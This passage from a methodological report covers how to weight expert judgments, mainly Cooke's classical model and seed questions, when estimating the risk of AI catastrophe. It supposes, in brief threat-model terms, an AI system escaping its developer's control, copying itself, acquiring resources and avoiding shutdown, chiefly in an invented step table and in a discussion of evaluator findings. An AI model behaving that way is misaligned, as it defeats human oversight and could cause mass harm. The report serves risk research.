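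The table shows invented answers from two experts about a catastrophe by 2040 in which an AI system escapes human control.

| Step, given the steps above it | Possible seeds | Expert C | Expert D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can work for weeks without human help | Results for unreleased models | 90% | 80% |
| A model acts outside its developer's control | Unpublished safety tests | 50% | 40% |
| Nobody contains it within a month | Time taken to contain past cyberattacks | 20% | 5% |
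| It kills more than 10% of humanity | None | 10% | 0.1% |
| All four steps | | 0.9% | 0.0016% |

The experts' final answers differ by a factor of about 560. Most of that comes from the last step, where they differ by a factor of 100 and there are no seed questions. They nearly agree on the step with the best seed questions. Splitting the target helps the analyst locate the disagreement, but not decide which expert to believe.

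Real disagreements look similar. Rodriguez and Harris report that in the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. If a catastrophe requires such AI, then once it exists the sceptics' probability of catastrophe rises from 0.12% to 0.13% and the concerned group's from 20% to about 23%, which leaves the groups about as far apart as before.

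Asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance and the sceptics 30%. A large part of their disagreement about risk by 2100 therefore seems to be about how soon things will go wrong. Karger also thinks the groups disagree about how fragile the world is. Part of the evidence is that people in the tournament who worried about one risk tended to worry about others.

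Analysts can write seed questions about the speed of AI adoption and the fragility of essential services. One could ask how many months passed between a model first succeeding at a kind of office task and a tenth of large firms using it for that task. Another could ask how many days hospitals took to restore normal service after each of last year's worst cyberattacks. Both questions test views on which the two groups differ, though neither is about catastrophe.

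Splitting an event into steps can make its estimated probability too low. Six steps with a 60% chance each have a combined chance of less than 5%, so an analyst can lower an estimate just by adding steps, especially if experts forget to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. A list of steps also covers only one route to disaster. The analyst should therefore also ask for the probability of the whole event, and have each expert explain any large difference between the two answers.

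The ammonia study mentioned earlier used seed questions about parts of a process, but it could not check the final answer. Nobody has tested whether weighting experts separately for each step gives better forecasts of AI catastrophe. Testing the method on ordinary events would be easier. An analyst could split next year's cybercrime losses into numbers of attacks, success rates and costs, weight the experts separately on each, and check whether the resulting forecast is more accurate than one using weights from a single set of seed questions.

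### Questions that resolve in 2030

Medium-term questions could fill some of the gap between forecasts over months and forecasts over decades. Sarma and colleagues want funders to support forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament already includes some. Its next set of questions resolves in 2030, about eight years after the participants answered. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. Others cover labour force participation in rich countries and the share of US output that comes from software and information services. Those two come closer to measuring AI's effect on society, although many other things affect them too.

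The answers will show whether people who were accurate over three years are also accurate over eight, and the Forecasting Research Institute plans to examine whether those people have different views on long-run risk. Even a good result would be limited evidence about accuracy over much longer periods. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 between accuracy over three years and over eight, between eight and 20, and between 20 and 80. If nothing else connects them, the correlation between accuracy over three years and over 80 is about 0.22. Of two forecasters, the one who was more accurate over three years would then be more accurate over 80 about 57% of the time.

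Learning the answers to medium-term questions may also do little to bring the two sides' views closer together. In the adversarial collaboration, participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would change their minds. The best one was expected to close only about one percentage point of an initial gap of about 25. The expected change is small when people think the result that would change their minds is unlikely. For example, the sceptics said their estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator such as METR found that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, but they gave that finding only a 1% chance. If it doesn't happen, consistency requires their estimate to fall only to about 0.09%.

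Such questions can still be useful as seeds. If the evaluator reports this finding, the sceptics will have been badly wrong about something both groups consider dangerous, and an analyst would have reason to trust them less on the next question of that kind. An analyst convening a panel now can include a few questions for 2030 with little extra effort, provided someone keeps the answers and has a budget to score them.

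## Which experts the scores would favour and whether that is legitimate

The analyst's choice of seeds also affects which experts gain influence. Ten seeds about benchmark scores would probably favour AI researchers over superforecasters, while ten about laboratory trials could do the opposite. Before anyone answers a question, the analyst should know which groups the seeds are likely to favour and be able to defend the outcome to the groups that would have less influence.

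### Steinhardt's benchmark contests

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, ran some of the earliest tests of who forecasts AI progress well. In August 2021 he commissioned forecasters from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy, to predict the best scores on four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. They expected the best score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, to be 12.7% in June 2022, but it was 50.3%. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, but slightly overestimated progress on recognising deliberately altered images.

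Later summaries disagree about whether researchers or superforecasters erred more, probably because Steinhardt changed his mind. In 2022 he thought, based on informal conversations, that researchers would have done even worse than the Hypermind forecasters. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he compared formal forecasts and concluded the opposite. He ranked the Metaculus crowd and himself about equal at the top, followed by the AI experts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, then that tournament's superforecasters, and Hypermind last.

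By 30 June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's forecasts. The MMLU result was far above the Hypermind forecasters' range, even though they had a month longer and could have read his predictions.

The order of the two middle groups was provisional. The tournament's questions covered 2024 and 2030 but not 2023, so Steinhardt used Metaculus's updated forecast for 2024 in place of the actual scores. Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'. The figures for MATH were 25% and 15%. The tournament results described earlier came later and support his ranking. Some of the experts' advantage may have come from hearing sooner about Minerva, a model that raised the MATH record from 7% to 50% at about the time the first forecasts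 were due. The superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2024 was then only 55%.

Two results are far too few to set weights. The classical model would give Steinhardt a calibration score of about 0.94 and the Hypermind crowd about 0.19, so both would pass a cut-off of 0.05. Hypermind's form limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which may have made them look more overconfident than they were. Researchers who register forecasts may also be better at forecasting than those who don't.

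Still, the contests hint that people who have practised calibration do better on ranges. For MATH in 2024, Steinhardt and the tournament's experts had almost the same median, 80.7% and 80%. His 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. According to Metaculus, the result was half as likely to exceed his figure as theirs. Steinhardt credits his calibration practice for the difference. Superforecasters have had this practice too, whatever the subject, so an analyst who skips the training session gives them an advantage that has nothing to do with AI.

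### Later contests and the groups they favour

Seed questions can also cover measures other than benchmarks. An analysis on the website of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, which offered cash prizes, underestimated progress on benchmarks. They overestimated it on measures of compute and research publications and, to a lesser extent, on economic measures. Someone who expected fast progress on every measure would have scored better than the other forecasters on the benchmark questions and worse on the rest.

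The survey of forecasts for the end of 2025, which Epoch AI helped to analyse, had 421 participants. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those who expected this before 2030 tended to make higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but were about as accurate overall. Even this unusually bullish group expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of only $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

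The table combines these results with the trials described earlier.

| Kind of seed | Who would probably gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores a year or more ahead | AI researchers, and anyone who expects fast progress | Steinhardt's 2023 ranking and the tournament's AI results |
| Results for unreleased models | Laboratory staff, unless they skip questions about their own company | Access to private results |
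| Trials of how much AI helps beginners | Superforecasters | They beat virologists and biosecurity experts on the biology trial |
| Growth in compute and research papers | People who expect slower progress | The Metaculus tournament |
| AI companies' revenue | People who expect fast growth | The survey for 2025 |
| Attacks, shutdowns and official responses | Perhaps risk specialists | A guess |

These contests don't separate laboratory staff from academics, so we can't tell from them which group would do better if laboratory staff skipped the questions where they have an insider advantage. Differences between groups also tend to be small when the questions are mixed. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all resolved questions.

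### How much the answer depends on the group

Whether experts or superforecasters get more weight now makes little difference to timeline forecasts. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute compared the two groups on its standing panel. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Both groups' median forecast was an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

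Moving all the weight from one group to the other would therefore shift the date by three years. The typical expert's own uncertainty spanned far more than three years, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters again gave the earlier date, 2028 compared with 2030, for AI to reach 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Both dates may be too late, given how quickly METR's measurements rose while the survey was open.

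In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, the institute asked experts and superforecasters how large AI's impact will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the groups. An analyst who favoured experts in 2025 because they expected a larger impact would have much less reason to do so now.

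Risk is a different matter. The tournament's experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 six times as high as its superforecasters did.

But performance weights apply to individuals, and a group's median can hide wide disagreement within the group. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. If two laboratory researchers carry most of the weight, an analyst can't infer the panel's combined judgment from what laboratory researchers think on average.

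### Reputation as an alternative to scores

Seed scores are sensitive to the choice of questions, but the evidence is mostly against trusting the most eminent people instead. Hanea and colleagues report that research has found no correlation between a person's credentials or peer recommendations and the quality of their judgments about uncertain facts. The typing experiment, in which full professors did no better than assistant professors, fits that pattern. Hanea and colleagues add that selecting by reputation can exclude knowledgeable people before anyone has tested them, and they would look for variety in age, experience and field instead.

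In *On the performance of social network and likelihood-based expert weighting schemes*, Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang used data from the Delft panels to compare several ways of weighting experts, including one based on citations. Citation-based weights beat equal weights in most cases, but the combined answer was sometimes so badly calibrated that they rejected the method as an alternative to performance weights. Part of its advantage may have come from relying on fewer people, which produces a narrower range.

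On an AI panel, weighting by citations would also penalise company researchers who can't publish their work. Reputation still matters under performance weighting, because it affects who gets invited, and only invited experts can earn a seed score.

### When one or two people carry the panel

The classical model concentrates weight on a few experts because the calibration score falls steeply as misses accumulate. Suppose ten experts answer ten seeds and have equal information scores. One expert's ranges contain eight of the true values, three experts' contain six, and the other six experts' contain four. Each expert's misses are split evenly between values above and below the ranges. With no cut-off, the first expert gets 72% of the weight, the next three share 27%, and the remaining six share 1%.

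A simple way to report this is the effective number of experts, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. It is ten for ten equally weighted experts and 1.8 for the panel above. An analyst who publishes a result from "ten experts" should publish the effective number beside it.

The standard procedure for choosing a cut-off can concentrate the weights further. In the optimised weights that Hanea and Nane report for the first ice-sheet panel, only two experts have non-zero weight. Those two combined had a higher calibration score than either alone, so the concentration did not obviously hurt. Removing one of the two lowered the score only slightly.

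Removing Expert 3, who had no weight, lowered it from 0.7 to 0.3. Experts without weight still help to set the range of possible values. Hanea and Nane conclude that "weight zero does not mean value zero". They also argue that other experts have usually already contributed what the unweighted experts know, and that the unweighted experts are a reserve in case someone drops out.

That is limited comfort to the people left out. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into differences of that size, and an expert who affects only the ends of the scale has very little influence on the panel's answer.

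Concentrating weight on a few experts can also make the combined judgment worse. In a defence study with 13 seeds, three experts tied for the best possible calibration score, but their combination performed worse than the best individual. Leaving out one of the three restored the score. Hanea and Nane suspect the cause was how the experts' answers were correlated. If two people dominate an AI panel, the analyst should check whether they work together or rely on the same sources.

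### Cooke's case for accepting the result

To address whether a public body can legitimately rely on two people out of 20, Cooke and Goossens begin by separating three purposes a panel might have. A census describes the spread of opinion in a field. A political consensus gives each interest group its share of the weight. In a rational consensus, the parties agree on a method for producing the answer before they know what the answer will be, and they don't have to adopt the result as their own belief.

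Cooke sets four conditions that such a method must meet:

| Principle | What it requires | What it would mean on an AI panel |
|---|---|---|
| Scrutability | Reviewers can see all the data, including experts' names and answers, and reproduce the result | The analyst publishes the seeds, answers and calculations |
| Empirical control | The analyst checks experts' numbers against observations | Relevant seeds exist |
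| Neutrality | The method encourages honest answers and doesn't bias the result | The seeds don't systematically favour people who expect fast or slow progress |
| Fairness | Nobody prejudges the experts before processing their answers | Employers, titles and views on risk don't affect the weights |

Once the parties have agreed to the method, they can reject the result only by showing that it violated a necessary condition nobody had mentioned. This protects AI panels, where a company might otherwise accept a low estimate of risk and attack a high one.

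Goossens and Cooke also explain why the alternatives are less neutral than they look. Relying on disinterested experts fails because experts have jobs, mortgages and reputations, and they would disagree even without these interests. Equal weighting can favour richer institutions, because they employ more experts. If 12 of 20 panelists work for AI companies, equal weighting gives the companies 60% of the total weight.

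Performance weighting reduces that problem but doesn't remove it. If the scores were pure luck, the top scorer would still come from a company 60% of the time, so the analyst has to balance the invitations whichever weights are used.

The four principles don't prove that the classical model is right. Goossens and Cooke call them necessary but not sufficient, and accept that a reasonable person could agree with all four yet reject a method that meets them. Hanea and Nane know of no one who has identified a further condition that the model violates, though they acknowledge that other researchers have proposed different axioms and that some consider the model unsuitable. The scrutability principle covers experts' names, but Cooke and Goossens offer their database to other researchers only in anonymised form. An AI panel could list its members publicly and let reviewers under a confidentiality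 agreement match names to answers.

### The analyst's power over the seeds

The most serious objection is that the analyst can decide the outcome by choosing the seed questions, while following every rule. Suppose one forecaster expects fast progress and another expects slow progress. On ten seed questions about benchmarks, the true values fall into the first forecaster's four intervals with counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1, and into the second's with counts of 0, 1, 4 and 5, because the second often guesses too low. With equal information scores and no cut-off, the first forecaster gets 99.97% of the weight. If the analyst had asked about compute and research papers instead, and the first forecaster had guessed too high as often as the second guessed too low on benchmarks, the second would get 99.97%. If half the questions were about benchmarks and half about compute and research papers, with the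 same pattern of errors, the two forecasters would get equal weights.

An honest analyst could make any of these choices without noticing the effect. Agreeing on the formula in advance doesn't help much if one person then picks the questions, so the parties should also agree on how to pick them.

People worried about AI catastrophe and people sceptical of it could each nominate two reviewers from outside the panel to check the draft calibration questions. The reviewers would see the questions without the answers, write down which experts they expect each question to favour, and strike out up to a fifth of the drafts. The analyst would then draw the final set at random from the rest, taking a fixed number from each subject. A reviewer who already knows an answer should say so and leave that question to the others.

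The other safeguard is to publish everything. Hanea and Nane want analysts to report the seed questions and whether each is domain or adjacent, and prospective or retrospective. For AI, the release should also include which questions reviewers rejected and why. Anyone who thinks the set had too many benchmark questions can then remove some and recalculate the weights.

Neither safeguard catches a mistake that both camps make. If everyone assumes that benchmark scores are a good guide to danger, the reviewers will all approve the same bad seed questions.

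### Minority views

Performance weighting can give a dissenter no influence or nearly all of it. Suppose 19 of 20 experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and one puts it at 30%. With equal weights, the combined estimate is 2.45%. With performance weights, it could be anywhere from 1%, if the dissenter scores badly on the seed questions, to nearly 30%, if the dissenter has by far the best score.

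Methods that don't use seed questions can also reduce the weight given to a minority view. Cooke and Goossens quote guidance for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission under which an analyst who wants to represent the wider community might give an outlier on a panel of five a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5. Seed questions at least let a dissenter gain weight by answering them well.

The better reply is that the analyst can show decision makers every expert's answer and reasons alongside the weighted average. Hanea and colleagues mention an argument for not combining answers when different schools of thought give very different estimates. If the estimates are 1% and 30%, a minister probably learns more from the two explanations than from any number in between.

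### Conflicts of interest

Company staff may own shares that gain value if people believe AI is powerful, and may lose from regulation if people believe it is dangerous. The scoring rule gives them a reason to answer the seed questions honestly, but nobody can score their answer about a catastrophe in 2100. An employee could therefore earn a large weight on the seed questions and then slant their answer to the target question without being penalised.

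Performance weighting makes this worse. Suppose an employee believes the risk is 5% but says 0.1%. This lowers the panel's answer by about a quarter of a percentage point if the employee has 5% of the weight, and by about two points if the employee has 40%.

Excluding company staff would remove some of the best-informed people, and other experts also have something at stake. People at organisations that campaign about AI risk may depend on donors who share their concern, and an academic may have defended one position for years. It is fairer to have everyone declare their interests before the session, on the consent form that some panels already use, and to publish the result with and without each group, so that readers can see whether removing company staff changes the answer a great deal.

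The organiser needs to be independent as well. Sarma and colleagues' call for independent forecasting institutions matters even more here, because whoever runs the panel also controls the seed questions. One participant in Steinhardt's contest skipped the MMLU question after seeing GPT-4's result months before the public did, but an analyst shouldn't count on people to do this without a rule.

### Expertise that the seeds don't test

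A specialist in hospital emergencies may know better than anyone how many people would die if a cyberattack shut down a city's hospitals for a month. But if the seed questions are about AI models, that specialist will probably give poor ranges and get no weight, even on the part of the target question where their knowledge matters most. The same could happen to someone who studies how governments respond to disasters.

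The analyst can sometimes fix this by splitting the target and writing separate seed questions for each field. Otherwise the specialist may be more useful off the panel, helping to write the questions or explaining to the others how hospitals cope. But the specialist would then have no direct say in the panel's estimate, which is hard to justify when no seed question tested the relevant knowledge.

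Cooke and Goossens say that if an analyst can't find relevant seed questions, rational consensus isn't a feasible goal and the analyst should aim for a census or a political consensus instead. They leave the judgment of relevance to whoever commissioned the study. On a subject as contested as AI catastrophe, reviewers from both camps should also have to agree that the seeds are relevant. If one camp's reviewers can explain why the seeds miss the knowledge that matters, the analyst loses the main argument for weighting the experts unequally.

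## Choosing between performance weights, a pass mark and equal weights

Many analysts will have seeds that are neither clearly relevant to the target nor clearly useless, which leaves them with a score for every expert but no obvious rule for how much weight to give it. The choice of rule can change the answer severalfold, as an invented panel shows. Three new experts, A, B and C, have given ranges for a set of seeds and estimated the chance of some AI catastrophe.

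| Expert | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2% |
| B | 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.075 | 10% |
| C | 0.0005 | 2.5 | 0.00125 | 30% |

With performance weights and no cut-off, A gets 84% of the weight, B gets 16% and C gets 0.3%, so the panel's answer is about 3.3%. A pass mark of 0.05 excludes C, and weighting A and B equally gives 6%. Weighting all three equally gives 14%.

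Experts gave ranges for the seed questions, but the target is the probability of a single event, so the analyst has to justify using the seed scores at all. The information score is the harder of the two to defend, because a single probability has no width. Leaving it out makes little difference here, lowering the performance-weighted answer from 3.3% to 2.8%.

C's poor calibration score is a reason to trust C less, but it doesn't show that 30% is too high. If C's ranges were too narrow, C is overconfident, and overconfident people tend to give probabilities too close to 0% or 100%. But the most extreme estimate on this panel is A's 2%. The analyst should check whether the true values C missed were above or below C's ranges. If they were mostly above on questions about AI progress, C has been underestimating AI, and 30% might even be too low.

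### The case for each rule

Performance weights have the best record when the seeds are relevant. The evidence includes the tests on held-back seeds described earlier and a comparison by Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) of ways to turn a panel's answers into a single prediction. The median of the performance-weighted distribution improved on a plain average of the experts' medians by 58%, and the median of the equal-weighted distribution improved on that average by 29%. Half of the gain therefore came from combining whole distributions, which doesn't require seeds.

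*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical training institution scored significantly better than their students on technical questions, as they should if the seeds are relevant. But the paper also criticizes early comparisons for judging performance weights with the same formula and seeds used to set them. The later tests on held-back seeds answer the objection about reusing seeds, and the comparison of predictions uses a different measure from that formula.

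An analyst who only half trusts the seeds can average the two sets of weights. On the invented panel, this gives weights of 59% for A, 25% for B and 17% for C, and a combined answer of 8.7%. But nobody can calculate how far to trust the seeds.

A pass mark uses the scores only to identify large failures, and scores are more reliable for that than for grading good experts. But a tiny difference in score can decide whether an expert is included. If B had scored 0.049 instead of 0.05, the panel's answer would have fallen from 6% to 2%, while the performance-weighted answer would hardly have changed. A pass mark may also exclude most of the panel, since about three-quarters of the experts in Cooke's panels scored below 0.05. At that rate, there is a 24% chance that nobody on a panel of five would pass, so the analyst needs a lower mark or a fallback.

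A pass mark is even riskier when the seed questions depend on one another. A mark of 0.05 should reject 5% of perfectly calibrated experts, but in Calleo's simulations of such questions it rejected up to 68% of them.

Equal weights require no claim that the seeds are relevant, which is why Hemming and colleagues recommend them when relevant seeds can't be found. They also stop the analyst from deciding the outcome by choosing the seeds. But one extreme answer can dominate the result. C's estimate alone supplies 10 of the 14 percentage points in the equal-weight result, and the panel's median is only 10%.

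Discussion can sometimes correct an outlier without any scores. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues describe a panel that estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one of the experts said 0.5 or less, but the outlier pulled the average up to 10.16. After a discussion, three people changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. Outliers caused by a misunderstanding are easy to correct this way, but the participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration talked for many hours and still disagreed about AI risk.

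The analyst can also use the seed questions only for training. Experts answer them, see how often their ranges missed the true answer, and then turn to the target questions. Relevance to the target questions matters less when the seeds are for practice. The scores on these seeds describe how experts judged before the training, so an analyst who wants both training and weights needs two sets.

Finally, the analyst can publish all three results (3.3%, 6% and 14%). Readers then see how much the result depends on the rule, but they can also pick the number they like. Naming the main result in advance reduces that problem. Agreement between the three figures would be only mildly reassuring, because they all come from the same three people.

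### What AI risk studies do now

No published study of AI risk appears to have weighted human experts by their scores on seed questions. The closest use of Cooke's weights is on panels of language models answering exam questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports that the panels' accuracy rose from 85.9% with five seed questions per subject to 87.4% with fifty.

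The most detailed elicitations come from SaferAI, a research organisation that published its method and a first application in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides a risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each step succeeds, and the damage per attack. Experts then estimate how each figure would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.

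SaferAI follows the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Experts give private estimates, discuss them, and then privately estimate again. They also practice with simple calibration exercises, and superforecasters question the experts' reasons during the discussion.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses equal weights in its model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached, nine took part, and each gave about 50 estimates. A computer simulation combined the estimates by repeatedly picking one expert at random, with equal probability, and using that expert's figures for every part of the attack. The calibration exercises were training, and the method does not use their results to weight the experts.

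The ransomware results have the same weakness as the invented panel. A minority of very high values raised the mean estimate of total risk above the middle half of the distribution, so combining the nine experts' estimates differently could have changed the result considerably.

Murray and colleagues checked whether the experts' stated uncertainty made sense. Someone far from the group's average should usually give a wide range, so they calculated the correlation between each expert's distance from the average and the width of their range. It varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. They caution that this doesn't measure calibration, since all the experts might be far from the truth. Weighting people by it would reward them for agreeing with the group. Simple checks also turned up two odd sets of answers. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the level without AI, and another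 gave the same estimate however capable the AI model was. An analyst can query answers like these without seed questions.

SaferAI also tested a reviewer of its estimates for a world without AI by secretly changing three of 12 probabilities and the reasons given for them. For example, it cut the chance that an attacker could collect the victim's files from 90% to 25%. The reviewer objected to all three changes. This is encouraging, but SaferAI had warned the reviewer that some values might be false, and it judged the reviewer's answers against its own estimates instead of known facts.

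Adding real seeds to such a study would be feasible. Under IDEA, experts give a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies in between. Hemming and colleagues convert these answers to a common level of confidence by stretching each side of the range in proportion. If an expert says 20 to 60, with a best guess of 30 and 60% confidence, the 90% range is

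$$30 - (30-20)\times\frac{90}{60} = 15 \quad \text{to} \quad 30 + (60-30)\times\frac{90}{60} = 75.$$

An analyst could then count how often the true values fell inside the experts' ranges. The classical model also needs a median, and SaferAI treats the best guess as the most likely value, which can differ a lot from the median in a skewed distribution. Asking for percentiles on the seed questions would be simpler. Most of SaferAI's targets are quantities or success rates over many attacks, so range questions suit them much better than they suit the chance of a catastrophe.

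Effort is probably one reason nobody has done this. Hanea and Nane call the classical model "fairly demanding", and SaferAI's experts already needed up to a month of part-time work for one risk model.

Larger surveys use equal weights too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) averages the answers of 272 experts. On average, they put the chance that dangerous AI capabilities will cause catastrophic harm within five years, if nobody adds safeguards, at 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The interval shows how precisely the survey measured average opinion, and it would be just as narrow if all 272 experts shared the same mistake. Saeri and colleagues say the averages summarise beliefs, not calibrated frequencies.

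### Checking risk estimates against outcomes

Jackson and colleagues explain in their September 2026 workshop report why this is hard to improve on. Insurers can compare a model of flood risk with records of floods, but AI risk models can't be checked this way because the catastrophes they describe haven't happened and there are few good records of near misses. Nobody can show that an untested model is valid, but waiting for a disaster to test it would defeat the purpose of building it.

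Ordinary attacks are of limited help. Sources differ widely on how much damage an attack caused, and databases of software flaws seldom record whether AI was involved. As attackers adopt AI in ways that are hard to detect, researchers will also find it harder to compare attacks that used AI with attacks that didn't.

The workshop's most practical suggestion is to test parts of a risk model by comparing the experts' predictions with the results of trials that measure how much AI helps beginners. SaferAI wants to register such predictions before the results come out. If it recorded each expert's prediction separately, the same trials would also provide calibration questions on the panel's own subject.

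Jackson and colleagues also leave open whether superforecasters can usefully estimate technical quantities, such as how much a given capability helps with one step of a cyberattack. Until someone tests this, it seems sensible to use superforecasters' skills to question the experts, as SaferAI does.

Workshop participants favoured using several risk models side by side, as weather forecasters do. Forecasters can also weight their models by past accuracy because they see new outcomes every day. There is no such record for AI catastrophe, so the comparison with weather forecasting mainly supports publishing several results, not weighting them by accuracy.

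Different weighting methods can give different risk estimates and still lead to the same decision. Suppose two safeguards cost the same, and all three invented experts agree that the first would halve the risk and the second would cut it by a tenth. The first is better whether the risk is 3.3% or 14%. The choice of weights matters much more when a regulator has to decide whether the risk is above 5%.

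### A decision procedure

The analyst should choose the rule before anyone sees the target answers. The right choice depends on whether the seeds are relevant and on their effective number.

| Seeds | Main answer |
|---|---|
| Not clearly relevant to the target | Equal weights, with seeds used only for training |
| Relevant, but worth fewer than about eight independent ones | Equal weights, with a follow-up conversation for anyone who scores very badly |
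| Relevant, and worth about eight to 15 | A low pass mark, such as 0.01, with equal weights above it |
| Relevant, and worth more than about 15 | Performance weights, if they are stable |

These thresholds are judgments, not results. They reflect the simulations described earlier of how often overconfident experts pass.

1. Ask reviewers from both camps whether the seeds test something the target requires, in a format close enough to matter. If the seeds fit only part of the target, use the scores only for that part.
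2. Estimate the effective number of seeds. The survey formula given earlier is a cautious first estimate. Calleo shows that sorting answers into four intervals removes some of the dependence between them. By Calleo's formula, the 16 seeds in eight related pairs that earlier counted as 3.6 would count as about seven, if the correlations describe how surprising the true values were to the expert.
3. Choose the main rule from the table and write it down.
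4. Leave out each seed in turn, then each family of related seeds. If the answer crosses a level that would change the decision, go back to equal weights.
5. Publish the main answer with the results of the other rules, every expert's own estimate, and what any excluded experts believed.

Few AI panels will reach the last row of the table. Calleo shows that if every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of seeds is equivalent to at most about 15 independent ones. In three social science studies with related questions, 18 to 21 seeds were equivalent to only 11 to 13 independent ones. A ransomware panel like SaferAI's, with a dozen varied seeds from unpublished trials, might justify a pass mark.

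The invented panel belongs in the first row because its target is a catastrophe and its seeds are range questions with no clear link to that target. The panel would report 14% as its main answer and publish 6% and 3.3% beside it. The experts should spend most of their discussion on why C says 30%.
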